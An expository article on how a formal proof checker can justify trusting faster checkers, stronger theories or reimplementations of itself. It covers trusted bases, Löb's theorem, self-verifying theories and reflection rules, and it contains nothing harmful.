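# How a verification system can justify trusting extensions of itself

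## What a verifier trusts, and four ways to extend it

A verifier, or checker, is a program that takes a claim and evidence for it, then accepts or rejects the claim. In the best understood case, the claim is a mathematical statement and the evidence is a formal proof, one so complete that a machine can check every step. People write such proofs with proof assistants, large programs that help them find a proof and then check it. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use proof assistants to prove theorems, and engineers use them to show that a chip or an operating system meets its specification.

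Verifiers change over time. Users want faster checking or an axiom the system lacks, developers rewrite the code, and someone may propose a trained model as judge where no formal checker applies. Each time, the people who relied on the old verifier need a reason to rely on the new one. They already trust the old verifier, but whether it can be used to justify the new one depends on which part of the system changes.

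### Theories, proofs and checking

A theory here is a formal language with a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference. *Formal systems* gives the textbook definition of a proof as a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Everything below also assumes that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A machine can then decide whether any given sequence is a proof.

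Arithmetic gives a small example. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, x′ stands for the number after x, so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. Two axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. With the usual rule that equals may replace equals, 1 + 1 = 2 has a three-line proof:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0′′

A checker works through the proof from the top, comparing and replacing symbols without interpreting them as numbers. Line 1 matches the second axiom, with 0′ in place of x and 0 in place of y. Line 2 matches the first axiom, with 0′ in place of x. For line 3, the checker takes line 1, replaces 0′ + 0 with 0′, as line 2 permits, and confirms that the result matches line 3 as written. If line 3 had ended in 0′′′, the comparison would have failed and the checker would have rejected the proof.

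Adding a few more axioms and the principle of induction gives Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but checking whether a statement is one of them is still routine. A complete checker for this theory can be very short. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes one, written for teaching, that has 234 lines of Python. Finding proofs is much harder, but the programs that do it can use any method, however unreliable, as long as we accept only the proofs that pass the checker.

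### Consistency, and two senses of soundness

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, a theory that proves a single contradiction can prove every statement.

"Sound" has two meanings here. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements, and a checker is sound if it accepts only what its theory proves. Neither property guarantees the other. A checker without bugs will still accept false statements if its theory has a false axiom, and a checker with a bug may accept a false statement that its sound theory does not prove.

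Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, divide the problem further, into three questions: whether the logic is sound and consistent, whether the prover's source code is faithful to that logic, and whether the runtime (the software that executes the code) does so correctly. The first question concerns the soundness of the theory, while the soundness of the checker, as a program running on a machine, depends on both of the others.

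### Statements about proofs as statements about numbers

An old verifier can check a claim about a new one only if the claim is expressed in the language of the old verifier's theory. The language of arithmetic can describe only numbers, but Kurt Gödel's method of coding turns such claims into statements about numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives each symbol a number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the prime mark, 3 for "+" and 5 for "=". A string of symbols becomes a list of numbers, and the list becomes a product of prime powers, with the first entry as the exponent of 2, the second as the exponent of 3, the third as the exponent of 5, and so on. The formula 0 = 0 yields the list 1, 5, 1 and so the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Line 2 of the proof above, with seven symbols, has a code of about 9.5 trillion. Such codes are impractical for calculation, but the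 translation works in both directions. Each code stands for only one list because factorisation into primes is unique. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the list 1, 2 and hence the expression 0′.

A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it too has a code. Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check on codes. There is therefore a formula Prf(x, y), built from nothing but arithmetic and logic, that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. The provability statement for a sentence s follows at once:

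Prov(s): there is an x such that Prf(x, code of s).

If s has a proof, the theory also proves Prov(s), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. The proof has a specific code n, and even weak theories can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of s. If s has no proof, the theory may be unable to prove that s is unprovable, because no finite calculation can check every number.

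Consistency can now also be written in arithmetic, as the sentence "Prov(0 = 1) is false". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove this sentence about itself. It follows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. Suppose Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and add to it the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". The old axioms do not refute the new one, so the enlarged theory is consistent, but it proves something false.

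The same coding covers programs, including checkers. "The old theory proves whatever the new checker accepts" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and the old verifier can check a proposed proof of it like any other proof. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's, complicates the question of whether the verifier may then act on the result.

### Two designs for a proof assistant

A working proof assistant contains a lot of code, most of it for finding proofs. Designers use one of two ways to isolate a kernel, the small part of the code that alone decides whether the system accepts a proof.

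The LCF design is named after a family of provers that Robin Milner began in the 1970s. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) recounts that Milner's first system, at Stanford, stored whole proofs, which easily filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than 1 MB. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proof steps. The programming language made this safe by treating "theorem" as a protected type, so that only a fixed set of functions, one for each axiom or rule, could create a theorem. One such function might take the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem A and return the theorem B; given anything else, it fails. These functions are the kernel. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, counted eight primitive rules in the HOL prover and well over a hundred in another, Nuprl.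 Users can build procedures of any complexity on top of the kernel without proving them correct, since a mistake in one may make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

The other design satisfies what Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The assistant writes out the complete low-level proof as data, called a proof object, which a small independent program can recheck. Lean and Rocq work like this. A sceptic can write that program themselves and then doesn't have to trust anything else in the assistant. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such a program, describes the job as one that takes much longer than an afternoon but that an amateur can do.

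Paulson notes that an LCF system by itself produces no certificate for a sceptic to recheck, while proof objects can grow very large. The two designs now overlap, though. Harrison describes a version of HOL that logged every primitive inference so that an external program could check the log. Neither design guarantees soundness, since a single wrong inference function in an LCF kernel, or a single wrong case in a proof-object checker, makes it unsound.

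Both designs also depend on the kernel actually controlling what is accepted as proved. In 2026 an audit of Lambda Lab, a sibling project of Peano Lab, found four defects that together let its interactive proof builder report that it had proved a formula called Peirce's law when it had not. The underlying mistake was to trust the proof-finding layer's own record of success. The developers fixed it by putting every finished proof through a separate final check.

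### What the trusted base contains

The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted claim to be true. For a proof assistant it includes:

- The logic and the axioms, including any that a user has added.
- The kernel. Davis and Myreen give about 400 lines for HOL Light's.
- Whatever runs the kernel: compiler or interpreter, runtime, operating system, hardware. This is far larger than the kernel. Davis and Myreen put the source code of typical language systems at 15 to 50 MB, against a few thousand critical lines at most in an LCF-style prover.
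- The parser and the printer, which translate between the text a person reads and the formula the kernel checks.
- The statement itself, with every definition it uses.

The last item differs in kind from the others. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates two questions: is this a proof in the given system, and does it prove what its author claims? A machine can answer the first, but a person has to answer the second by comparing the formal text with the intended meaning, because that meaning is informal. That person needs to read only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and can leave the proof to the checker.

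The list doesn't include proof-finding procedures, and leaving them out is the main achievement of both designs. Users once had to trust these procedures too. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, who helped build the prover NQTHM, that for years anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, because the program was longer.

A user can also enlarge the trusted base without changing the kernel. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a command that proves a claim by running compiled code. The command is fast, but it adds Lean's compiler and runtime to what must be correct, so Lean records each use as an extra axiom.

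### Four extensions and what each puts at risk

Much of what users call extending a proof assistant does not change its trusted base. A new search procedure in an LCF system, however elaborate, needs no justification because every inference still goes through the old kernel. An extension does need justification when it can accept results that the kernel has not checked. Harrison warned against adding one "obviously sound" rule after another to a prover, because such rules have often turned out to be unsound. Four cases need separate treatment.

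Suppose somebody adds a faster checker for the same theorems and leaves the axioms unchanged. To establish a formula of propositional logic, for example, the old checker requires a step-by-step derivation, while the new one computes the formula's truth table and accepts the formula if every row is true. The new checker could accept a statement that has no proof in the old sense. Trust in it can be justified by a proof, accepted by the old checker, that every statement the new one accepts also has an old-style proof. The thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover* sets this standard for a tower of eleven checkers, each of which must accept only what the lowest could in principle have accepted.

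Moving to a stronger theory is different because its purpose is to prove statements that the old theory could not. The new axioms may be false or may contradict the old ones, and careful coding cannot prevent this. A conservative extension, such as adding a definition, does not carry this risk because it proves no new theorems in the old language. Moving to a stronger theory therefore requires a good reason to believe that the new axioms are true, or at least consistent with the old ones. Such reasons tend to come from a theory that is stronger still. For example, Mario Carneiro's proof that the theory of an earlier version of Lean is consistent assumed standard set theory together with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that standard set theory does not prove they exist.

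Developers may also write new code for the same theory, keeping both the axioms and the proof format. The only doubt is then whether the new code implements the theory correctly, and that doubt is reasonable. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reports that the Lean 3 kernel had no known soundness bugs (errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement) in its entire release history, but that developers introduced some when they extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly for speed. Carneiro lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as remedies. A proof that the new code accepts only what the theory proves would fully justify trusting it. Agreement with independently written checkers on a large body of proofs is a weaker substitute.

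The remaining case is a judge that does not check proofs, such as a language model that reads an argument and returns a verdict. No set of rules defines what it should accept, so there is nothing to prove it correct against, and any of its acceptances could be wrong. Probabilistic proof systems, which Pollack discusses, can also err, but users can make the bound on their chance of error as low as they like. A learned judge has no such bound, so its justification would have to be a measured error rate on cases with known answers, plus a reason to expect the same rate on the cases it will judge.

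These standards variously require a theorem about a program, a belief about axioms, or a statistical estimate. The old verifier can check the theorem if the theorem has a proof in the old theory, but it has no obvious way to supply the belief or the estimate. What can the old verifier establish about the new one, and what must its users assume without proof from it?

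## Why a verifier cannot vouch for its own equal

The most useful thing an old verifier could prove about its replacement is that every statement the replacement accepts is true. Users could then rely on the new verdicts as they did on the old ones. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s rules out such a proof if the old verifier's theory is consistent and the new one's is at least as strong.

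### Three conditions on provability

Let T be a theory with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic to reason about them, such as Peano Arithmetic (PA). As before, Prov(s) is the sentence of arithmetic that holds exactly when T has a proof of s. Löb's proof uses three facts about it, the derivability conditions, in which the arrow means "if … then":

- D1: if T proves s, then T proves Prov(s).
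- D2: T proves Prov(s → t) → (Prov(s) → Prov(t)).
- D3: T proves Prov(s) → Prov(Prov(s)).

D1 holds because T can check any given proof by calculation. D2 holds because writing a proof of s → t, then a proof of s, then the line t gives a proof of t, and T can carry out that reasoning about codes. D3 has the same content as D1, but as a theorem of T instead of a fact we observe from outside. Grobner (2026) points out in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that D3 is the condition most likely to fail in very weak theories.

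The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, and Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies one. For any formula C(x), there is a sentence B such that T proves "B if and only if C(code of B)".

### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves Prov(s) → s, then T already proves s. The proof below follows the sketch in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Suppose T proves Prov(s) → s. Then each of these lines is a theorem of T:

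1. B ↔ (Prov(B) → s), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Prov(B → (Prov(B) → s)), by D1 from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. Prov(B) → Prov(Prov(B) → s), by D2 from line 2.
4. Prov(B) → (Prov(Prov(B)) → Prov(s)), by D2 again.
5. Prov(B) → Prov(Prov(B)), by D3.
6. Prov(B) → Prov(s), from lines 4 and 5.
7. Prov(B) → s, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. B, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
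9. Prov(B), by D1 from line 8.
10. s, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof first uses the supposition at line 7, so the six lines before it hold for any s. Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin, who had asked in 1952 whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. For such a sentence H, the equivalence includes Prov(H) → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

If T is sound, Prov(s) → s is true for every sentence s. But T can prove this implication only when it can also prove s itself, in which case the implication is unnecessary.

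Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where s is a contradiction. Con(T) is the sentence "Prov(0 = 1) is false". Since T refutes 0 = 1, it proves that Con(T) is equivalent to Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T). Dropping D3 does little to avoid this result, because Grobner cites a version by Robert Jeroslow that needs only D1 and D2, for a slightly modified consistency sentence.

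### Successors and circles of successors

Arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for all of its own sentences, so the claim "everything the new verifier accepts is true" has to be stated as an infinite list, with one entry for each sentence s: if the new theory proves s, then s. Suppose T proves every entry on this list for a successor theory U, and also proves that U proves whatever T does. T can easily prove the second part if U is a copy of T, or T with extra axioms. Under these two assumptions, T proves for any s that if T proves s, then U proves s, and therefore s. By Löb's theorem, T proves s. Since this works for every s, T proves everything, including 0 = 1. A consistent verifier therefore can't prove the whole list even for an exact copy of itself.

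The obstacle is narrower than it may look. For any particular number n, T does prove "if n codes a proof of s, then s", a fact that Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits to Gödel. If n really codes a proof of s, T proves s outright and the implication follows. If n doesn't, T refutes the "if" part by calculation. So a successor that hands over each proof for inspection causes no difficulty. The trouble starts when the old verifier has to approve verdicts in advance, knowing only that some proof will exist, and replacing a verifier means doing exactly that. (An agent that designs its own successor is in the same position.)

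Could several verifiers do together what one cannot do alone? Suppose A proves that whatever B proves is true, B proves the same about C, and C proves the same about A. Take any sentence s.

1. B proves "if C proves s, then s".
2. A can check that proof by calculation, so A proves that B proves "if C proves s, then s".
3. A vouches for everything B proves, including this, so A proves "if C proves s, then s".

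A now vouches for C directly, without B. The same steps remove C, so A proves "if A proves s, then s" for every s. By Löb's theorem, A is inconsistent. A longer circle can be reduced in the same way, one member at a time.

Proving only consistency does not help either. Suppose A and B each prove that the other is consistent. A can then prove that if A were inconsistent, B would be too, because B could confirm A's contradiction by calculation while also proving that A is consistent. Since A proves that B is consistent, it also proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem A is therefore inconsistent.

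A chain of verifiers, each vouching for the next, can continue forever without returning to its start, but only in peculiar cases. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes a computable infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next proves no false statement of the form "some number has this checkable property". In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) call theories in endless descending chains of consistency strength artificial, since the theories mathematicians actually use show no such descents. They also proved that the chain must end if each theory has to prove the next sound for a much wider class of statements, those about all sets of numbers, provided that the theories are themselves sound for that class and extend a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers.

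A proof in T of T's own soundness would be weak evidence that T is trustworthy, because broken systems can produce such proofs too. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its own soundness, and a checker with a bad enough bug would accept a proof of its own correctness. If T satisfies the derivability conditions, the proof would actually show that T is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem.

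### What a verifier can prove about weaker theories

A theory can still justify trust in a weaker one. Primitive recursive arithmetic, for example, is a theory of computations that use only loops with a limit fixed beforehand, and its induction is correspondingly restricted. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (Freund, 2017) cites a result of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that Peano Arithmetic (PA) is equivalent to primitive recursive arithmetic plus one statement for each property P that arithmetic can express: "for every number n, if primitive recursive arithmetic proves P(n), then P(n)". PA therefore also proves "if primitive recursive arithmetic proves s, then s" for each sentence s. A verifier for PA can thus fully justify a successor for the weaker theory, but the successor can't prove some of the theorems that PA can.

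PA can also get surprisingly close to itself. For every finite selection F of its infinitely many axioms, it proves that F is consistent. Although no formula defines truth for all of arithmetic, for each n there is a formula Tr_n that defines truth for sentences up to complexity n, where complexity counts how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. Given F, the proof in PA runs roughly like this:

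1. Any proof from F can take a form, usually a longer one, in which no line is more complex than the axioms in F and the conclusion. PA proves this.
2. Choose n large enough to cover all such lines. The axioms in F satisfy Tr_n, because PA has them as axioms too, and the rules of inference lead only from sentences that satisfy Tr_n to others that do.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every line satisfies Tr_n. But 0 = 1 does not, so no proof from F ends there.

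PA can use the same tools to prove that each of its finite parts is sound as well as consistent. Any library of finished proofs uses only finitely many axioms, so a PA verifier can prove the soundness of a successor that can recheck the whole existing library. The successor falls short only when a later proof needs an axiom outside its finite selection.

Any actual proof of a contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it would fall within one of the parts that PA proves consistent. These separate results do not give PA a proof of its own consistency. Each part has its own proof, with its own Tr_n, and PA cannot merge these proofs into one because n has no upper limit.

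### Willard's self-verifying theories

Gödel's theorem requires a certain amount of arithmetic, and the logician Dan Willard looked for theories that have less. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) starts by adding one axiom to an existing set: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one." The new theory proves its own consistency in one line, but it is usually inconsistent, because Gödel's argument applies to it. Earlier logicians, including Stephen Kleene, therefore hesitated to use such axioms. Willard found starting theories that stay consistent when the axiom is added.

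Willard's theories give up the totality of multiplication, the principle that for every x and y there is a z with x × y = z. They treat "x × y = z" as a relation between three numbers and do not include the axiom that z always exists. Many of them still prove every theorem of PA that ascribes a checkable property to all numbers, once the theorem is rephrased in terms of this relation. Gödel's theorem does not apply to Willard's theories, roughly because reasoning about proofs requires building large codes out of smaller ones, and these theories can't prove that the large codes exist.

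How much arithmetic a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on the kind of proof. A theory can keep the axiom that every two numbers have a sum and still prove its consistency under semantic tableaux, a method that refutes a statement by splitting it into cases. This method lacks modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B, so a proof cannot build on theorems proved earlier. Ordinary proofs have that rule, and for them the theory must give up even the axiom that every number has a successor. Willard credits Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay, who drew on others' methods, with showing that natural theories with the successor axiom cannot prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs.

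Fedor Pakhomov objects that these theories are not completely natural, because some of their axioms come from the diagonal lemma. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) presents a theory with no self-referring axiom. It has two standard axioms about sets, one axiom that defines the levels of a hierarchy of sets, and for each number n an axiom that n exists. Any single proof uses finitely many of these axioms, and some finite structure satisfies them all, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. Pakhomov shows, with considerable work, that the theory can carry out a version of this argument about itself. The theory still cannot prove that every number has a successor, or that the ordered pairs drawn from any two sets form a set.

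Another fair objection is that Willard's theories assume their consistency instead of proving it. Willard largely agrees, comparing the axiom to an instinctive faith and calling it less than a full-scale proof. He argues in its defence that every way around Gödel's theorem has some built-in weakness, and that people could hardly motivate themselves to think without some tentative presumption of their own consistency. The axiom also has a technical purpose. Without modus ponens, a proof can draw inferences only from axioms, so a theorem stating consistency could not be used in later proofs.

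The defence has some appeal as a psychological remark, but it gives a user no reason to trust the system. That reason has to come from Willard's proof, in a stronger theory, that the axiom does not make the system inconsistent. A verifier that cannot assume that any two numbers have a product, or cannot reuse its lemmas, is also a poor tool for proving things about programs.

### Artemov's instance-by-instance proofs

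In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Sergei Artemov keeps ordinary arithmetic but disputes what Gödel's theorem shows. He distinguishes two ways to state that PA is consistent. One is the single sentence Con(PA), "for all x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The other is an infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) is the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Gödel's theorem concerns the single sentence, but Artemov argues that David Hilbert, whose programme of the 1920s called for consistency proofs, had the series in mind.

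If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by calculation, and nobody disputes this. Artemov asks for more, a "selector proof", which consists of a computable function that turns every n into a PA-proof of C(n), together with one finite PA-proof that the function always succeeds. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, constructs such a function. Given a PA-proof D:

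1. Join all the formulas in D into one long conjunction, and find an n large enough for Tr_n to cover it.
2. PA proves the conjunction, since D itself contains a proof of each part.
3. So PA proves that every formula in D satisfies Tr_n.
4. PA also proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr_n, and hence that 0 = 1 is not in D.

PA can verify that this recipe works for every D. It therefore proves that for every D there is a proof that D is free of contradiction, but not that every D is free of contradiction, which would be Con(PA). Artemov replies to the charge of special pleading that mathematicians already accept proofs of this form. For instance, the textbook proof of complete induction is a recipe that yields a separate derivation for each formula. Grobner extends the construction to standard set theory and its extensions.

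People accept the mathematics but disagree about whether it counts as a consistency proof. One difficulty, raised by Artemov, is that a much simpler function also meets the formal definition. It checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the function writes out the calculation as a proof of C(n). If n does, the function derives C(n) from the contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this function never fails, and the same method works for inconsistent theories. Artemov answers that a consistency proof needs both the formal pair and an ordinary mathematical argument that D cannot contain a contradiction, and the simpler function lacks that argument. Telling a consistency proof from the simpler function takes informal judgement, but so does the usual reading of Gödel's theorem, because PA proves some contrived consistency sentences that logicians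 set aside as not expressing consistency.

That is a reasonable answer to the trivial function, but Artemov's own recipe has a related weakness. It applies to any theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, even an inconsistent one. If we add 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom, step 2 still proves the conjunction, including 0 = 1, and step 4 still returns a formal proof that 0 = 1 is absent. Artemov replies that the informal argument then fails, and that the formal version only certifies that the argument used no outside principles. But then the evidence for consistency is our acceptance of the axioms, which we had before the proof. The 2024 paper nearly concedes this when it says that the proof's value depends on how far we trust the theory.

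Gadsby shows that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). This condition is trivial when W is T itself, but informative for other theories. PA can certify some theories slightly stronger than itself in this sense, so moving to them adds no risk of contradiction beyond PA's own. It cannot certify PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom, which is the usual first step in strengthening a theory.

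Gadsby also lists the Paris–Harrington principle among the statements with selector proofs in PA, though it is a standard example of a natural statement that PA cannot prove. If a selector proof is enough to say that PA proves its own consistency, then PA also proves Paris–Harrington. Artemov accepts this conclusion, but it suggests that "proves" no longer has its usual meaning.

A further objection concerns the purpose of a consistency proof. In *Provability of Consistency*, a posting to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Freund (2019) argued that Hilbert's programme was really about reflection, meaning that when a theory proves that all numbers have some checkable property, they should in fact have it. The single sentence Con(PA) is enough to guarantee this. In a reply under the same title, Artemov (2019) called Freund's view a retrospective reading, since nobody in the 1920s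 could express such claims in arithmetic.

Whatever Hilbert meant, a user who replaces a verifier needs a reflection principle, and the 2026 paper tries to supply one. Suppose PA proves that every number has the property F, but some number n lacks it. PA would then prove both F(n) and its negation, so some number k would code a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov says the selector proof rules out any such k, but it only provides a PA-proof that k codes no contradiction. If k did code one, PA would be inconsistent and would still prove that k did not. One must therefore already trust PA to conclude from its proof that k codes no contradiction.

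Artemov concludes that a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI is gone. That may be right for a prover that certifies each derivation it has already produced, though checking a derivation for a contradiction was never hard. Approving a successor's verdicts before seeing the proofs requires the general step from "provable" to "true". Grobner, who is sympathetic to the project, states that selector proofs do not provide that step.

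## Accepting a faster checker that proves nothing new

A consistent verifier cannot prove that everything an equally strong verifier accepts is true. But it can often prove the weaker claim that the other verifier accepts only statements the first could also prove. This is enough to justify using a faster checker, as long as users accept one assumption about the old verifier that the old verifier cannot prove.

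### From a verdict to a theorem

Call the old checker A and the new one B. Prov(s) now means that some formal proof of s passes A's check. Suppose the proof of s is very long, and B can confirm s quickly by another method. Using B in place of the proof takes five steps:

1. Someone writes a proof, which A accepts, that for every s, if B accepts s, then Prov(s).
2. B runs on a particular statement s and accepts it.
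3. The run is a finite calculation, so A proves "B accepts s".
4. From 1 and 3, A proves Prov(s).
5. Users conclude s.

Step 1 happens only once, and it doesn't require B to accept everything provable or even to halt on every input. Harrison notes that for many search procedures nobody can guarantee either, and that a proof of halting may need much deeper mathematics than a proof of correctness. In step 3, people normally trust the machine that ran B, because writing the calculation out as a proof could use up the time they had saved.

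The first four steps need only A's own axioms and rules. Step 5 needs more, because A has proved only that a proof of s exists, not s itself. A could conclude s from "if Prov(s), then s", but by Löb's theorem it can prove that implication only if it already proves s.

Jared Davis's talk *Milawa* (2005), about the prover of that name, lists three ways to take the step. Users can accept s because they find the proof about B convincing. They can translate B's run into an ordinary proof, which may be too large to check. Or they can give A a new rule.

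### The reflection rule

The rule lets A accept s once A has proved Prov(s). Its safety depends on whether the provability statements A proves are true, because if Prov(s) is true, s already has a proof without the rule.

Suppose A is 1-consistent, meaning that whenever A proves that some number has a given checkable property, such as coding a proof of s, such a number exists. In any proof that uses the reflection rule, the first use depends on a proof of Prov(s) in the old system. So s has an ordinary proof, and we can replace that use of the rule with it. Repeating this removes every use of the rule, so the enlarged system has exactly the same theorems as the old one.

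Ordinary consistency would not be enough. The earlier example, Peano Arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", is consistent but unsound. This theory proves that PA proves 0 = 1. Since it contains PA, it also proves that it itself proves 0 = 1. Adding the reflection rule would therefore make 0 = 1 provable.

Unlike the rule, the axiom scheme "if Prov(s), then s" adds theorems, because an axiom can be used inside an argument that starts from a supposition. Suppose Prov(0 = 1). The axiom then gives 0 = 1, a contradiction, so Prov(0 = 1) is false. The enlarged theory therefore proves that A is consistent, which A could not prove. The rule does not allow this argument, because it applies only after A has proved Prov(0 = 1) outright, and a 1-consistent A never does.

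Prov refers to proofs in the old system, without the new rule. Harrison shows why a single predicate cannot also cover proofs that use the rule. If it did, A would prove "if Prov(Prov(s)), then Prov(s)" for every s. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence Prov(s), A would then prove Prov(s), and the rule would give s, for any s. Researchers working on the prover Nuprl avoided this by numbering the uses of the rule. Any use inside an encoded proof had to have a lower number than the use that referred to that proof.

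### How much shorter proofs can become

In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh introduced the reflection rule for arithmetic, now known as Parikh's rule. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains that adding the rule to PA gives no new theorems but makes some proofs much shorter. PA cannot prove that provability with the rule is equivalent to provability without it. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) calls provability with the rule "fast provability".

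A short argument by Solovay (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, shows how large the saving can be. Let J(n) be a tower of powers of 2, with J(0) = 0 and J(n+1) = 2 to the power J(n). J(5) is 65,536, and J(6) already has 19,729 digits. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence Φ equivalent to "Φ has no PA-proof with a code below J(1000)". PA can now reason as follows:

1. If Φ has a proof with a code below J(1000), then PA proves Φ.
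2. If it has none, PA can confirm this by inspecting every number below J(1000), and the record of that inspection is a proof of Φ.
3. Either way, PA proves Φ.

This proof of Prov(Φ) has a code below J(10), according to Solovay. If PA is consistent, Φ itself has no proof with a code below J(1000), because PA could check such a proof and refute Φ. Parikh's rule then gives Φ from Prov(Φ) in one more line. The argument still works if J is replaced by any computable function that PA can prove always gives a value, so no such function limits how much the rule can shorten proofs.

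Koskensilta (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, a reply in the same discussion, starts from the fact that PA proves each of its finite parts consistent. PA also has a single proof that it can do this for every finite part. One such part contains every axiom of up to N symbols, where N is enormous but easy to describe. PA therefore has a short proof of the statement "PA proves that this part is consistent". But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a direct proof of the part's consistency must use an axiom from outside the part, and every such axiom has more than N symbols.

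Neither example is a theorem anyone would want for its own sake. Harrison asked whether such sentences are more than theoretical pathologies, and found that nobody had given grounds for an answer. The practical case for faster checkers has to show that they help with ordinary statements.

### Proving that 1,000 is even

Suppose a theory defines "even" by two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even, then n + 2 is even. To prove that 1,000 is even, we start from 0 and apply the second rule 500 times. If the theory writes each number as 0 followed by that many prime marks, the lines of the proof, which name 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, contain 250,500 marks in total. Doubling the number we want to prove even roughly quadruples that total.

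The alternative is to write a test and prove it correct:

- test(0) = yes
- test(1) = no
- test(n + 2) = test(n)

We first prove the theorem that for every n, if test(n) = yes, then n is even. The case of 0 follows from the first rule, and the case of 1 holds because the test returns "no". For n + 2, a "yes" means that test(n) was also "yes", so n is even by the induction hypothesis, and n + 2 is even by the second rule. To prove that 1,000 is even, we apply this theorem to 1,000 and let the kernel run the test.

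Running the verified test still takes 500 steps, but the system doesn't record them in a proof. Each of the 500 inferences adds to a proof that the system has to build, store and check. In *Reification by Parametricity*, Gross, Erbsen and Chlipala timed both methods in Rocq for the number 2,000. Repeated use of the rules took 1.8 seconds, and the verified test took 0.004 seconds.

The test counts down by twos, so it is slow for very large numbers. In an example from Gross and colleagues, it took more than three minutes to show that a product of nine tens is even. They then wrote a test that works on the expression instead of its value. It counts a product as even if either factor is, and it finished instantly. Before this test can run, a small program must translate the expression into a data structure, a step called reification. The correctness theorem states that if the test accepts the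 data structure, the number that the structure denotes is even.

Both theorems conclude that a number is even, not that its evenness is provable, so step 5 is unnecessary and the kernel needs no reflection rule. Löb's theorem is no obstacle because evenness, unlike truth, can be defined in arithmetic. This method, usually called proof by reflection or proof by computation, needs a separate correctness theorem for each class of statements and a kernel that can run programs.

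### Extensible verifiers and metafunctions

The logician Martin Davis and Schwartz, in *Metamathematical Extensibility for Theorem Verifiers and Proof-Checkers* (1977, published in a journal in 1979), designed a verifier that could keep accepting new rules. They wanted it to be sound, extensible and what they called stable, meaning that extensions must not damage its soundness. The verifier keeps a library of theorems and a library of inference rules. Each rule is a mechanical test of whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

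Anyone who wants to add a rule must supply a proof of its "justifying sentence", the claim that any conclusion the rule draws from theorems is also a theorem. The verifier checks this proof with the rules it already has and then adds the new one. The proof for a later rule may use all the rules accepted before it.

Davis and Schwartz proved that no sequence of such additions lets the verifier accept a statement that the original version could not prove. The crucial case is a line derived by a newly added rule. The original version can prove that the premises are theorems and can prove the justifying sentence, so it can prove that the conclusion is a theorem of the version before the addition. To get from this to an actual proof of the conclusion, the argument assumes what they call weak ω-consistency, which plays the same part here as 1-consistency. They point out that the verifier cannot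 prove this about itself, since its own consistency would follow. Their design has no explicit reflection rule, but the program takes that step each time it adds a rule to its library.

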